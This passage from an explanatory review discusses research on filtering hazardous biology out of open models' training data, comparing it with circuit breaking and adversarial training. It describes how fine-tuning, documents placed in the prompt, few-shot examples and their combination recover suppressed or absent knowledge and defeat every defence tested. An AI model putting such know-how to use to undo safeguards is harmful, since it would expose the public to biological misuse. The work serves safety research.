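Neither defence would slow down someone who has the model's weights and doesn't want the defence in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to protect open models by keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, so that there would be nothing to recover. The team came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

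The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers compiled a list of technical terms from a collection of papers on hazardous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage of higher-quality text. The weaker filter passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them, so only 4.96% of the documents in that stage were removed. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models repeated a small part of their remaining data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

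O'Brien and colleagues tested for hazardous knowledge with the biology section of WMDP, the benchmark that Łucki and colleagues used on unlearned models. Its questions cover published facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so the full benchmark would barely distinguish a model that knew the biology from one that used this shortcut. They therefore used two stricter versions. One removed the questions that three other models could all guess from the answer options alone, leaving 868. In the other, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

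For comparison, the researchers applied two post-training safeguards. The first, circuit breaking, trains small add-on components so that the model's hidden states for hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction, while those for ordinary text stay the same. The second adds latent adversarial training to circuit breaking, in which the researchers disturb the hidden states to provoke unwanted answers and train the model to resist.

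Before any tampering, the approaches suppressed the targeted knowledge about equally well. Filtered models scored at chance when they rated each answer separately, and circuit breaking was slightly more effective on the multiple-choice version. None of the approaches noticeably harmed general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues compared models pretrained on filtered data with models that had post-training safeguards, fine-tuning each on up to 305 million tokens of related biology papers over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well. They stopped after two passes through the available text, so the results don't show how the filtered models would have fared with more training. The published curves also average four attacks, though an attacker would care only about the most effective one.

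### Suppressed and absent knowledge compared

These experiments include a control that most unlearning studies lack, a model trained on filtered data. If circuit breaking had removed the biology knowledge, restoring it should have taken about as much training as teaching it to the filtered model. It took less than a tenth as much, so by the definitions used here the knowledge was suppressed.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a set of ordinary encyclopaedia articles, instead of biology texts. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. WikiText might contain a little relevant science, but if the regained knowledge had come from there, the filtered models would have learned it too.

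The contrast may be slightly overstated. A keyword filter that removes one document in twelve must also remove plenty of harmless virology. That background makes related facts easier to learn, as knowing the moves did for Marosi and Antal's chess models, so the filtered models could have learned slowly partly because they lacked it. This would help a developer who wants a durable safeguard, but it would make the filtered model a less exact control.

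The result also covers only two post-training methods. Lee and colleagues' distilled networks came close to models trained on filtered data in small experiments, so a long enough post-training treatment might eventually match filtering.

### Where filtering fails

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. Filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model, but models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstracts. Because the two kinds of safeguard protect against different attacks, models with both resisted a wider range than models with either alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then also gave it the abstract, every defence they tested failed, including the combinations.

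The open-book result matters less than it may seem for information that is easy to find, because someone who can give a model the right paper can also read it. It matters more when a model searches the web itself and explains what it finds to someone who couldn't have understood the original.

Filtering also did worse than circuit breaking when the prompt contained 16 solved example questions. Disturbing the filtered models' hidden states raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. It did not help when the models rated each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' use of multiple-choice shortcuts rather than their knowledge of biology.

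To do more than leave the models ignorant, the researchers mixed false biology into the training data, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. The false biology slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because it still familiarised the models with the vocabulary.

The choice of models also limits these findings. They had no chat training and were not competitive with other open models of their size. They were tested on short factual questions, which are very different from planning or troubleshooting laboratory work. The attack was also fairly short, at 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money.

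They think good data would be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. That seems plausible for knowledge that few people have, but getting data is a weaker obstacle where the relevant papers are public and an attacker only has to collect them.

### Facts and dispositions

Two other teams filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these teams and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

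Their explanation is that models learn facts and dispositions from different sources. The result of a particular virology experiment appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them has no other way to learn it. But a model can compose an insult from ordinary words and a general idea of what hurts people, which it will pick up from novels and news reports. Filtering out abuse may even backfire, because a model that has seen little of it may be worse at recognising a request for it.

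A model that knows little about hazardous biology might be harder to train to refuse questions about it, if ignorance makes harm harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models on web text after removing either whole medical documents or only the medical words and phrases within documents. They then taught the models to refuse medical questions and answer others.

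The model trained with only medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents filtered out learned poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering gives a model an easy cue, since it only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Abusive text offers no such cue because its words are common. The cue is also coarse. Simple probes could separate medical from other text in the filtered models' hidden states but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filters out a whole field may not be able to permit one part of it and refuse another.

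### Later tests of filtering

Two follow-up studies from 2026 used smaller language models than O'Brien and colleagues did, so the studies can show how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but not whether the result holds at the size of leading models.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering hurt medical ability more in larger models. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

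The fine-tuning results were less impressive. Among the largest models, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU to match the unfiltered model on medical text. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, raised the number of tokens needed to only 1.5 times that of the RMU model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that document filtering can be undone with even less fine-tuning. Its largest model, with about a billion parameters, was trained without the most medical fifth of the text. It matched the unfiltered model on medical papers after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words), whereas O'Brien's models had resisted 305 million tokens.

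The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the model predicted the text of papers from PubMed, a medical archive, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to factual questions. A text of 75,000 words is too short to teach medicine, but it could teach a model that has mostly read educational web pages a lot about how medical papers are worded, and that alone would improve its predictions. The low figure is probably better evidence about style than about facts. Even so, it shows how much a durability figure depends on the test used, so it would be unwise to quote "10,000 steps" as a property of filtering in general.

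Glarou and Jaggi also improved on filtering by taking one step of gradient ascent, every 50 steps during pretraining, on some of the medical documents they had removed. Their billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The gain was only threefold in their smallest model. General text prediction barely got worse, but performance on biology questions fell slightly more than with filtering alone.

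This case is odd under the definitions used here. With the filtered model as the control, the recovery ratio is about 20, so the material was harder to teach than if the model had never seen it. Luo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in their grammar networks, and the need to undo a learned aversion could explain part of the ratio here too. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after a longer attack. Every model in the study did reach the unfiltered model's level on medical text, however, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest one saw in pretraining.

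Filtering has also worked outside language, in models trained on protein sequences, which developers typically release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data selectively reduced performance on viral protein tasks, and that performance tended to fall more in larger models.

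### Released models and closed ones

Policy advice has begun to reflect these results. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences available for open models. But it warns that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities, and it recommends several layers of protection.

Less is known about how well safeguards in the models people download would withstand further training. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Readers can't tell from those statements whether a given model lacks knowledge of a subject or only refuses to discuss it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists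 testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. The fine-tuning studies above used released models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, but they tested whether refusals survived, not whether the models had any hazardous knowledge to reveal.

A useful report on a released model would plot how often its safeguards fail against the amount of further training, with separate results for harmless and hostile data, using the strongest attack the testers could find. Testing before release matters because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public, so a developer who discovers an attack that takes few resources a week later can only warn people.

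A company that keeps its weights private avoids most of this problem. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model unless the company sells that service, in which case it can select the training examples, protect the refusal directions and test the result before anyone uses it. It can also update its external filters when someone finds a way through. However, Rathi and Radford cite easily found jailbreaks that get past these filters, and a thief who took the weights would avoid them altogether. Filtering the training data would still help against both jailbreaks and theft.

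A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is a weakness of filtering but can also be useful when the weights are private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect the model to a library of sensitive biology for vetted researchers and withhold the library from everyone else. With open weights, anyone who had the papers could connect the model to them.
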